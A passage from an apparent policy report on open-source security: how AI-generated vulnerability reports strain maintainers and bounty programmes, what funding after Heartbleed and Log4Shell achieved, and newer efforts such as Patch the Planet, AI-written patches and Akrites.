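Liu and colleagues also followed their own advice and sent 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. The reports emphasized tests, verified claims and a person who would answer questions. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had given no clear verdict on the other 14. However, the researchers chose which bugs to report, and they measured whether maintainers accepted the bugs, not whether they fixed them.

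There is less evidence that a proposed patch gets flaws fixed. FuzzingBrain's developers say a clear report with a small test and a patch is the quickest way to get a fix, but they don't compare reports with and without patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) stresses that the company's engineers sent patches as well as reports, yet Lbath and colleagues put the share of flaws fixed in that programme at 24%. A patch saves the maintainer time only if it is good, and some of those OSS Scanner sent to curl were not.

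Removing duplicates saves the maintainer time and can also change the share counted as fixed. If a sender makes 100 reports about 80 different flaws and the maintainer fixes 40 of the flaws, the share is 50% by flaw but can be as low as 40% by report if each duplicate counts as unfixed. Senders can easily remove their own duplicates, but they usually can't see what others have reported privately. The maintainer, or a service that handles reports for many projects, can more easily spot duplicates from different senders.

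Agreeing on a pace for reports makes sense when a maintainer has little time, but nobody has tested whether it changes the share of flaws fixed. In the available data, that share doesn't consistently fall as the average number of reports per project rises. FuzzingBrain sent an average of 2.4 reports per project and the GitHub pilot sent 16.5, yet maintainers fixed similar shares, 58% and 56%. Anthropic sent 7.5 per project, and maintainers patched 12%. A slower pace might matter more for a lone maintainer than for the well-known projects in the GitHub pilot.

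Many rejected reports describe something real that the project doesn't consider a flaw. Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection into five specific types, and three of them concern what the software is for: the reporter misused it, it was behaving as intended, or the problem was out of scope. Tests and patches don't help with these, but a threat model can, as it did in Apache's scans. The maintainer has to write the threat model, but only once, and anyone who later sends a report can use it.

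### How projects filter what they receive

Most filtering starts with a security policy, a page that explains where to send reports and which versions the project still supports. It can also list what doesn't count as a vulnerability. Many projects on GitHub also offer a private form for reports, and more are turning it on. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using the form at record scale.

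A private report goes to whoever administers the project's code on GitHub, who in a small project is often the only maintainer. The maintainer discusses the flaw and later publishes it on a page called a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), and Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* is a guide for people who have never handled one. The private reporting form makes it easier to report a flaw without exposing it, but also easier to send nonsense. GitHub says in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* that it is improving the form to reduce the burden of low-quality reports.

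A project can also require proof with every report. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google's bounty programme for open-source software and GitHub's own have adopted this rule, but nobody has measured its effect. It should reduce triage time, since a maintainer can reject a report in seconds if it doesn't include a test.

A project that accepts only working exploits may turn away reports of real flaws. Under such a rule, PHP's developers could have rejected an outsider's early warning about PHP2Shell, because nobody had a practical exploit at the time. The rule would also favour the approved organisations that can use restricted models to develop exploits. Requiring an input that reliably crashes the program would be fairer, because people can produce one with public models or ordinary fuzzing tools.

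Limiting who may send reports is riskier. Most of the finders credited in 2026 were newcomers, so a project that accepted reports only from people with a track record could miss a large share of real flaws. Limiting how many open reports a newcomer can have at once would be safer. A newcomer could still report a serious flaw, but would have to choose the best findings from a scan instead of sending them all.

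Liu and colleagues suggest that projects ask for reports in a standard format and screen them for common errors before anyone investigates. A script could check that the function named in the report exists and that the test runs on the current version. The first check would have caught curl's example of a report about a nonexistent function. But someone has to set up and maintain the script. An attacker could also send a harmful program disguised as a test, so projects should run tests on an isolated machine.

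### Why cash bounties came under strain

A bug bounty pays people for reporting real flaws, but AI has made it profitable to send reports that are mostly wrong. Suppose a project pays $500 for a vulnerability, and one report in 20 describes a real one. Each report then earns its sender $25 on average. If a report takes five hours to write, the sender makes $5 an hour, and few people would bother. If AI cuts the work to ten minutes, the sender makes $150 an hour. If the project spends three hours triaging each report, it takes 60 hours on average to find one real flaw.

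Better models solve this problem, but they also lead to more reports of real vulnerabilities. A project that receives five times as many, as curl did, needs five times the budget to pay the same amount for each, and its maintainers still have to write the fixes.

Bounties may also achieve less when many people are already searching. curl received more reports of real vulnerabilities after it stopped paying bounties than before. Bounties can still be useful when nobody would otherwise examine the code, or when a finder might sell an exploit to criminals.

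Companies with much larger budgets have also had to cut back. GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October 2026, Google paused submissions of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. Liu and colleagues write that Google and HackerOne suspended some reporting channels under growing pressure from AI-assisted reports.

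HackerOne also hosts the Internet Bug Bounty, which uses money from companies to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. Lbath and colleagues cite the programme's page among the sources reporting that flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed. A shared fund like this can reward people for finding flaws in a project that has no money, but the project still needs someone to fix them.

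Lbath and colleagues recommend that bounty programmes and other funders spend more on reviews, patches and fixes for older versions than on finding additional flaws. They present this recommendation as a deduction from their results, and nobody has tested it. In the earlier backlog example, fixing a flaw from a bare report takes five hours, so the $500 bounty would pay for the fix at $100 an hour.

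## What the money raised after Heartbleed and Log4Shell bought

Twice in the past twelve years, a single flaw in an underfunded project has frightened companies and governments into paying for more than bug hunting. Heartbleed, in 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Log4Shell, in 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record their activity. After each one, funders promised millions for maintainers, audits and tests. The results are some of the best evidence on whether grants can help projects now that AI tools report more bugs than their maintainers can fix.

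### Heartbleed and a team of two

OpenSSL has a feature for checking that a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message, states how long it is, and gets the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send one word, claim it was thousands of letters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

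Schneier recounts in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that an unpaid volunteer, a German graduate student, introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011 and a British consultant approved the change. Nobody reported the bug for more than two years, until a Google engineer did on 1 April 2014. A security company found it independently two days later.

OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April, six days after the report. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the hundred most popular websites installed it within 48 hours, but less popular ones took longer. Some systems were still vulnerable two years later, according to eWeek's *Heartbleed Remains a Risk 2 Years After It Was Reported*.

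At the time, OpenSSL had roughly two active developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and he lived on consulting work. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, described its finances in an essay that Zeus News reproduces. Companies paid $250 an hour for the developers' time, and Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts, or about 400 hours of work, that nobody was free to do. Nearly all such contracts paid for features a customer wanted rather than for reviewing or tidying the existing code.

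In the week after Heartbleed, about 200 people gave the OpenSSL project roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Marquess was grateful but thought that the project needed at least six full-time developers and that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them.

The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative that month to collect money from companies. At least twelve, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 or more a year for three years, for a total of $3.6 million, according to TIME's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug*. More companies joined, and Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015) put the commitments at about $5.5 million.

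The first grants, announced in May 2014, went to OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol project, whose software synchronizes computers' clocks (Linux Foundation, 2014). In early 2015 the Initiative added $60,000 for GNU Privacy Guard, an encryption program that Werner Koch maintained alone and with almost no income. Koch then raised more than $100,000 from other donors within a week, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

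These projects were all short of money, but their software was famous. The Initiative recognized this problem and began a census of open-source projects to find others that needed help. Census III later continued that work.

### What changed at OpenSSL

The Initiative paid for two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years and for an audit, according to OpenSSL (2023). Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown to 15, most of them volunteers, according to *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*. The Initiative also supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy.

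Walden compared OpenSSL's records before and after Heartbleed. Severity in the table is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| People contributing code per month | About 7 | About 21 |
| Unit tests (small automatic tests of parts of the code) | 42 | 152, by 2019 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |
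| Average severity of vulnerabilities | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, then 4.2 in 2017–2019 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden considers the number of known flaws a poor measure of security, because by that measure OpenSSL would have seemed safest when hardly anyone was checking it.

The team also became quicker to respond. Rich Salz, who joined it from the internet company Akamai, told Threatpost that people who sent in a patch used to wait perhaps three months for an answer. OpenSSL (2015) reported that in the year after adopting its security policy, the team fixed all four high-severity flaws in well under a month. The team had also rushed a couple of releases and introduced new bugs.

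Not all of this was due to the grant. Heartbleed also attracted researchers who wanted to find the next big flaw, and companies such as Akamai lent their own employees. Walden compared OpenSSL only with its own past. Isolating the effect of the money would require a comparison with a similar library that had an equally embarrassing flaw but got no grant.

The auditors examined a new version of OpenSSL in 2016 and reported two flaws that might let an attacker run code, two that might let one crash a program, and several minor problems. OpenSSL credits them with finding only one of its published vulnerabilities. By the end of 2019, it had credited Google's OSS-Fuzz with at least nine. But these counts can miss flaws that an audit catches before release. In a later audit, the auditors found two crashes in a new version, and the team fixed them before it came out.

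Most of the emergency money lasted only a few years. In SecurityWeek's *Evolution of OpenSSL Security After Heartbleed*, which has figures up to 2019, a member of OpenSSL's management committee said that nearly all of the money had ended and that two people were working on the code full time. Walden found that most of the improvements to the code had lasted, although the codebase had begun to grow again.

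Since 2020 OpenSSL has earned most of its income from support contracts. By August 2023 it had just over 70, which paid for eight full-time workers, two more than Marquess had asked for. Some customers wanted fixes for old versions, and others needed a certificate that their product met FIPS, the US government's standard for encryption. Few small libraries have anything comparable to sell. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation founded in 2020, replaced the Initiative.

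### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

Log4j records events such as logins, along with text that users have typed. One of its features replaced certain strings in this text with data from another computer. An attacker could type such a string into a search box or a Minecraft chat, and Log4j would fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. An outside contributor suggested the feature in 2013, and the Log4j team reviewed and accepted it, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

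A handful of volunteers maintained Log4j in their spare time. Nobody paid them directly for this work, according to Apache Log4j's *Log4j Support* page. iTnews reported in *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* that one maintainer had three GitHub sponsors before the flaw became public and 58 soon afterwards, most of them individuals.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. The maintainers released a fix on 10 December, after details had spread on Chinese social media. They had developed the fix in public because they thought Log4j was too widely used for an embargo to be practical. The Board thought it plausible that somebody had worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, but couldn't confirm this. By the end of December, the maintainers had published three more releases to fix related flaws.

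Updating everybody else's software took far longer. Many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or more. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its own systems. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3.3 million, about five times the German grant that Log4j's maintainers later received. Better funding for maintainers might prevent a flaw like this or shorten those 16 days, but it would do little to help other organisations update their software afterwards.

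The White House held a summit on open-source security on 13 January 2022. At a second summit in May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented a ten-point programme, *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022). They estimated it would cost about $150 million over two years, according to Dark Reading's *Linux, OpenSSF Champion Plan to Improve Open Source Security*. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged $30 million, a fifth of the estimated cost.

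Two parts of the plan would have been especially useful now. One was an annual review of up to 200 important components, including any repairs they needed (Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security*). The other was a group of up to 40 experts whom maintainers could call when a serious report arrived. The Stack's *10 point open source software security mobilization plan* gives the group's first-year budget as $2.75 million. That is less than $69,000 each for 40 experts, so most would presumably have been on call rather than full time.

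There seems to be no public account of how much of the $30 million was paid or how it was divided among the plan's ten points, so we can't say what the plan achieved or take the pledge as evidence that small projects got help.

### Alpha-Omega and shared staff

The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega fund has published more about its spending. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, averaging roughly $285,000 each. Some paid for security specialists who worked for a group of projects.

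In *Open Source Security*, Zhou describes two of these jobs, both for Python. PyPI, where programmers publish Python packages, had offered two-factor login since 2019 so that a stolen password wouldn't be enough to get into an account, but few people used it. Alpha-Omega paid Mike Fiedler to work on PyPI's security. Everyone who publishes a package there now has to use two-factor login, a requirement Fiedler introduced in stages and persuaded people to accept. Seth Larson, the other specialist, worked out a standard way for Python packages to list the components inside them, so that users can check whether the next Log4Shell affects them. Zhou points out that the meetings for such work take place during office hours, when volunteers are at their jobs.

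Zhou manages open-source funding at Amazon, which supports Alpha-Omega, and so has a reason to present the grants favourably. But PyPI's login rule is easy to verify and covers nearly 800,000 projects, most of which would never have applied for a grant. The rule is probably the clearest case of security money helping small projects.

Two-factor login does nothing about mistakes in the code, but it stops an attacker from taking over an account and publishing a harmful version, which is a real danger for small projects. In 2021 somebody hijacked ua-parser-js, a popular JavaScript package that had raised a total of $41.61 on one donation site, as Filippo Valsorda noted in *Professional maintainers*.

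ua-parser-js has since taken part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. This fund combines money with training, and Christian Grobmeier of Log4j thinks that such training might have prevented Log4Shell. In GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), the company reports 191 new CVE records and more than 600 leaked passwords or keys that participants found and dealt with. OpenSSL's history is a reason to be careful with the first number, which could mean more searching, more careful record-keeping or worse code. Some of the participants, such as the main version of Python, are also among the best-known projects in the world.

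### What Germany's contracts changed

Germany set up its Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for maintaining open-source software that other software depends on. The fund is now the main programme of the Sovereign Tech Agency. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) reports that it has supported 187 projects, with contracts that start at €50,000 and run for 6 to 24 months.

Log4j received €596,160 for 2023 and 2024. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Log4j* page says that the project's main maintainers had received no significant financial support before then, which means it came well over a year after Log4Shell. The money supported three of them, who automated releases so that they can publish urgent fixes faster and began publishing a list of Log4j's components. The contract also covered fuzz testing and better documentation. In Apache Log4j's *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech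 Fund* (2023), the team wrote that many of these improvements would have been impossible without the money.

GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* reports that when Grobmeier had money to offer, many maintainers on the team declined it because of taxes or because they already had jobs.

Domenech Burin, who works at the agency, has tried to measure what its contracts achieve. The study covers 12 code repositories from PyPI, curl, RubyGems (the Ruby language's package collection) and the programming language Fortran. It combines data from 62 similar repositories that got no funding to estimate how busy each of the 12 would have been without it. The estimated effects of funding, *δ*, are on a logarithmic scale, and the percentage change is (e^*δ* − 1) × 100.

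| Activity | *δ* | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.89 | +144% | 0.006 |
| Accepted proposals for changes | 1.01 | +175% | 0.04 |
| New issues (reported bugs and requests) | 1.25 | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | 0.82 | +127% | 0.16 |
| Releases | −0.65 | −48% | 0.06 |
| Contributors | 0.03 | +3% | 0.93 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if funding had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, funded projects wrote and accepted more code, but funding had no clear effect on closed issues, releases or contributors. Domenech Burin concludes that funding leads existing developers to do more work, but finds no evidence that it clears the backlog.

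Funding may still have had an effect, despite the lack of clear evidence. The best estimate is that closed issues more than doubled, but the study is too small to be sure. Even if they did, the backlog could have grown. If a project used to open and close 100 issues each quarter, these percentages would mean 349 new issues and 227 closed ones, adding 122 to the backlog every quarter. Some of the new issues may be funded tasks that the developers listed for themselves.

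None of the six metrics measures security, and the contracts had different aims. The curl contract was to fix 122 known bugs and support newer versions of HTTP, while PyPI's was mainly for new features. We can't tell from an average over such different work whether paying for security repairs gets flaws fixed faster.

### Does more money mean better security?

The largest study that does look at security is DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), which covers the thousand most popular packages in each of two collections, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. It uses Scorecard, an automatic tool that rates a project's security habits from 0 to 10 by checking, for example, whether someone reviews new code and whether the project has unfixed known vulnerabilities. Python projects with money from Tidelift, Open Collective or GitHub sponsorship of the project's organisation, rather than of individual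 developers, scored about one point higher than unfunded ones, or slightly more. In npm, some kinds of funding made no visible difference.

Funded projects in both collections did better at fixing known vulnerabilities. But here too, funders may simply prefer well-run projects, and DFRLab looked at the projects at only one point in time. A high score also doesn't prove that code is safe. An audit can remove a serious flaw without changing the score, and a project can gain points by adding a security policy under the right file name.

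DFRLab also describes how Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve their scores. Over 20 months, these projects' scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. This suggests that maintainers will do particular security work if somebody pays for it. When Tidelift asked whether they would continue without the money, 55% of the maintainers were neutral or said it was unlikely. The work may therefore stop when the funding ends, unless it is something permanent such as an automated test.

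Money for one security task can also leave a project without enough time for the rest of its work. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) advises funders to combine task-specific funding with money for general maintenance.

### The grants of 2026

The new AI models have brought another round of funding. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from seven donors: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These donors belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and DeepMind share a parent. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF are managing the money, and the stated aim is to help maintainers deal with the surge in AI-generated reports.

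Anthropic added $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation when it launched Glasswing in April. The Apache gift equaled more than 60% of the foundation's 2024 income, but came to only about $5,000 for each of its roughly 300 projects.

| Money | Promised | Known to have been granted or spent | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, 2014 | About $5.5 million | Two OpenSSL developers for three years, an audit, $60,000 for GNU Privacy Guard, and other grants | OpenSSL's code, tests and response times improved |
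| Mobilization Plan, 2022 | $30 million of the $150 million sought | No public total | None |
| Alpha-Omega, 2022 to March 2026 | Not comparable | Over $20 million in grants | Two-factor login for everyone who publishes on PyPI |
| German contract for Log4j | €596,160 | Pay for three maintainers | Faster release process; effect on security not measured |
| Seven donors, March 2026 | $12.5 million | No public breakdown | None yet |
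| Anthropic's gifts, April 2026 | $4 million | No public breakdown | None yet |

The rows don't add up to a total, because the same companies support several of these funds and may have counted some money twice.

The $12.5 million in March grants could pay to resolve all 4,458 unpatched reports on Anthropic's dashboard. In the earlier backlog example, a real vulnerability takes eight hours if the maintainer has to write the test and the patch. At that rate, the reports would take about 35,700 hours, which would cost $3.6 million at $100 an hour, or $8.9 million at the $250 that OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014.

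But those hours are spread over 680 projects, or about 52 hours each, which is too little work for anyone to leave a job for. The people who know the code may decline the money, as many of Log4j's maintainers did, or be too busy to earn it, as OpenSSL's maintainers were when Marquess had $100,000 in contracts waiting. An outsider would need time to learn each project, and some fixes take months however many people work on them. When the Linux Foundation announced the money, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps lead Linux development, similarly said that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He wanted OpenSSF's staff to help maintainers sort and process the reports.

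Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, hopes to bring AI help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 200,000 projects, $12.5 million is $62.50 each, which would pay for less than an hour of work at these rates. A fund this size can reach so many projects only through shared staff and tools.

### Salaries, audits, shared staff and credits

Paying maintainers has the best record for a project like OpenSSL, where someone was ready to work full time. For a smaller project, part of a salary might be enough. One paid day a week for 46 weeks is 368 hours a year, about 13 times the yearly total for a maintainer who has 33 minutes a week for security. At $100 an hour, it would cost $36,800, less than Germany's smallest contract. The maintainer would still need an employer who accepts a four-day week.

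Audits have become less valuable to projects that AI has already searched. They still make sense for new code before its release, or for a design problem like the one in Log4j, where the program did what its developers intended. An ordinary review may miss such a problem. Kasper (2015), a member of the OpenSSL team, told a cryptography conference that code reviewers aren't trained to find complex bugs and that few people are paid to look for them defensively. An audit, like any other list of flaws, is less useful without money for repairs.

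Shared staff can help maintainers who don't have time to take on paid work. A specialist could remove duplicate reports, test patches and write advisories for fifty small libraries, leaving only the final decision to each maintainer. But a specialist who spends a few days a year on each library won't know it well.

Credits for using AI models are the easiest thing for AI developers to give, and they cost a developer with spare computing power less than their stated value. They can save a maintainer time if the model writes a good test or patch. But a maintainer can't use them to pay rent or cover an afternoon away from paid work, so the $100 million in credits for Glasswing shouldn't be added to the $4 million in cash.

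### Who should pay

The Atlantic Council argues in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, a June 2026 article, that AI developers should do much more because their models produce the flood of reports. It calls their donations a genuine start, but wants them to support maintainers directly, publish more data about their searches, and stop using open-source projects as a testing ground to impress business customers. It adds that the developers would also benefit, since attacks on open-source software have affected OpenAI itself.

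AI developers also know which projects they are burdening. Suppose Anthropic paid $800 with each report, enough for eight hours of work at $100 an hour. At its average of 21 reports a day, that would cost about $6 million a year, 1.5 times what it gave in April. Paying per report would give Anthropic a reason to send only reports worth acting on. It wouldn't cover the reports that strangers produce with public or open-weight models, and those reports make up most of curl's load.

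An AI developer could reply that it didn't write the flaws and that the companies that have used the code for free for decades should pay. Marquess already argued in 2014 that such companies should pay, addressing the largest US companies that put OpenSSL into products without contributing anything. Companies do pay through support contracts like those at OpenSSL and curl. These contracts work much less well for a library like nghttp2, because many of the companies that depend on it don't know they use it, and each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

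Governments can pay for software that no company feels responsible for, as they do for roads. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the US government test ways to support the maintenance of open-source software that critical services depend on. But states also have a free-rider problem, because if Germany pays for Log4j, every other country benefits for free.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates companies that sell software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when they will have to take care in choosing open-source components, keep a list of them, and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. If they find a flaw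 in a component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written.

The Act largely exempts volunteers who don't sell their software, and gives foundations that support open-source projects lighter duties than manufacturers. It doesn't make anyone pay a maintainer. A manufacturer can meet its obligations by hiring the maintainer, or by repairing its own copy and sending the patch upstream. Maintainers may therefore get more reports from companies that had never contacted them. But more of those reports should come with a fix, and a manufacturer stays responsible for its product even if nobody upstream answers.

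## When someone else writes and ships the fix

Money does little for a maintainer who has no spare time. An engineer who arrives with a tested patch may help more, and OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits offer this through Patch the Planet. Maintainers apply with a short form, and those accepted get six months of ChatGPT Pro and a Trail of Bits engineer for a full week.

The week begins with the maintainers explaining what earlier audits covered and which parts of the code have had little attention. The engineer then searches the code with OpenAI's models. For zlib, a heavily reviewed compression library, a model built a complete fuzzing lab in under a day, which Trail of Bits estimates would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. In other projects, engineers had the models look for vulnerabilities closely similar to old ones, or ran several encryption libraries on the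 same input and investigated any differences in the output.

Next the engineer removes duplicates and false alarms and corrects the severity ratings, because the models tend to rate everything as critical unless told what the project considers serious. Good documentation helps, and the security notes of PyCA, which maintains encryption software for Python, greatly reduced the number of false alarms.

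The engineer reports what is left, privately if it is sensitive, and writes patches for some of it. The maintainer reviews each patch, may ask for changes, and merges it into the project's main code. Users get the fix only when the maintainer publishes a release.

Some maintainers need only a report of the flaws to fix them. The engineers privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. One flaw could cause the library to send saved cookies to more sites than it should. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

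In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 public changes to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them (58%). Many of these changes, such as new features, extra tests and a clearer confirmation message for PyPI's administrators, were not security repairs, so the number merged doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

### Two thirds of the issues had no patch

By the time of a later dashboard snapshot, Patch the Planet covered 72 codebases.

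| Stage | Number | Share of issues | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% | |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% | |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% | 100% |
| Patch waiting for the maintainer | 207 | 10% | 30% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% | 70% |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches, but these covered only 23% of the issues. If they had also merged all 207 waiting patches, the share of issues fixed would have risen to 33%. If the engineers had instead written a patch for every issue, and maintainers had merged 70% of those, it would have risen to 70%. So writing patches seems to limit fixes more than reviewing them does, even for a specialist firm with a restricted model.

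The time available may explain this. Each codebase had about 29 issues, so if the engineer spent one 40-hour week on each codebase, they had 84 minutes to find, check, report and patch each issue. About 19 issues per codebase still had no patch. At five hours each, a maintainer with 33 minutes a week for security would need more than three years to patch them.

But maintainers might not keep merging 70% if three times as many patches arrived. The engineers may also have started with the easiest problems. The merged and waiting patches add up to exactly 679, so either maintainers rejected none, or Trail of Bits leaves rejected patches out of the count and the true acceptance rate is below 70%.

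curl had its week in early June. The engineer's list contained 22 issues, and the team treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at the time. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. Over the following week, the number of curl vulnerabilities waiting for publication rose from 13 to 18, so at least four of the five new ones came from somewhere else.

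Other maintainers were more enthusiastic. The programme's website has nine unsigned testimonials, all favourable. One maintainer writes that the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had recently been through an audit and countless AI scans. Another says the patches needed only minor changes. But a third expects to need "a while to get through them all", and a fourth now has hundreds of reports to handle.

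The company chose which testimonials to publish, and the projects had to apply and be selected. Maintainers who apply probably have more time and interest than most, so we shouldn't expect a 70% acceptance rate from volunteers who never asked for help.

### AI-written patches

AI agents now help write a noticeable share of published security fixes. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code history behind GitHub's reviewed security advisories for signs of AI agents, such as a note naming Claude as co-author. They found a direct credit to an AI agent in 448 advisories. Another 21 advisories cited changes that added instructions or settings for an agent, which is weaker evidence.

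Together these made up 1.0% of advisories in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. The true share is probably higher, because projects often lose the co-author notes when they combine several changes into one. Some advisories were also matched by mistake. The researchers discarded 29 because a human contributor was called Devin, which is also the name of an AI agent.

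The advisories with AI involvement were about as severe as others from the same months, so maintainers aren't using agents only for trivial flaws. But the study doesn't measure whether the patches work. GitHub took an average of 22.0 days to review these advisories after publication and 19.5 days for others, a difference that could easily be chance. These review times don't measure how long a maintainer needs to check a patch.

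The delay at GitHub also matters because reviewed advisories trigger automatic warnings to projects that use the faulty code. On the more common of the two review routes, the median wait rose from 0.4 days between July 2022 and August 2025 to about six days for recent advisories. GitHub has been behind since May 2026, after nine months that brought three times as many advisories as a normal year. Even when an agent speeds up the repair, downstream projects may hear about it later than they used to.

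Evidence about the quality of AI patches is still limited. The 0.53% withdrawal rate at OpenAI's Defense Factory is encouraging, but it leaves out bad patches that nobody has noticed. One of the patches OSS Scanner suggested to curl would have created a vulnerability. Other security fixes also fail sometimes, and about 7% of those in the study of 4,080 fixes mentioned earlier didn't fully remove the flaw.

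Even a low error rate is a reason to review every patch. If a maintainer merges 20 patches without looking, and each has a 0.53% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − (1 − 0.0053)^20 ≈ 10%

With a 7% error rate, it would be 77%.

A reviewer also has to know what users depend on. A patch can stop an attack but break thousands of programs that rely on the old behaviour, which was one reason PHP's developers took so long over their fix. Trail of Bits has since published a tool that checks what else an AI agent changed while repairing a bug. Someone outside the project can run it, but the maintainer has to decide whether a change in behaviour is acceptable. Jia Tan won control of XZ Utils by first sending useful patches, so a maintainer can't safely merge a stranger's work just because it looks helpful.

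The maintainer also has to look after the patch once the engineer has left. New tests fail when the code changes, and a new scanner produces alerts that somebody has to read. A week of free engineering can therefore make a project safer but give its maintainer slightly more work every month.

### Akrites

Patch the Planet cannot help a library whose maintainer has disappeared, because nobody is there to apply. Akrites is meant to cover this case. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and OpenAI.

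Akrites' members want to stop overwhelming maintainers with separate reports of the same flaw, sometimes with conflicting patches. Under the plan, reports go to a shared security response team, which confirms the flaw, removes duplicates, works on a fix with the maintainer and coordinates its publication. The fix goes into the original project on the maintainer's terms. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, says AI is already finding flaws faster than maintainers can patch them.

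Each Akrites member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). That makes 20 to 200 engineers in total. By August, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of both Akrites and OpenSSF, had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates.

Suppose there were 3,000 reports, and 2,100 remained after duplicates were removed. At eight hours each, those would take 16,800 hours. Twenty engineers who each work 1,600 hours a year would need about six months, while 200 would need less than three weeks. However, the engineers may not work on Akrites full time, new reports keep coming, and maintainers still have to review every fix.

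Robinson's team was building its platform on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's system for coordinating disclosures, and adding language models to spot duplicates and draft patches. The team expected to start taking automated reports in September and planned to let anyone use the software. There seems to be no public count yet of the flaws Akrites has fixed.

#### Who decides that a project has no maintainer?

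If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish the fix itself. In an oss-security mailing list thread about GNOME's changes to its security process, one participant had heard that Akrites would take over whenever a project didn't fix its software fast enough. David Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the rule applies only if there is no active maintainer.

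His answer settles the simple cases. A maintainer who replies to every email but hasn't published a release in a year is a harder case. If Akrites steps in, it overrides someone who is still doing unpaid work, but if it waits, users stay exposed. The founders could reduce the conflict by announcing in advance how long a maintainer has to be silent before Akrites acts, and by handing the project back if the maintainer returns.

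Reports could also leak. At the 1% risk per person assumed earlier, the chance of a leak is 18% if 20 engineers see a report and 87% if 200 do. Akrites can lower the risk by showing each report to only a few people. But in October Chainguard, a founding member, published its corrected PHP packages hours before the official release, so the members may not all agree on when a fix can be made public.

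Akrites has also promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target their systems. If that means giving banks and power companies the fix early, it would protect many people who depend on them. But other users of the same library would get the fix later, and each early copy would increase the risk of a leak.

### Gold Eagle

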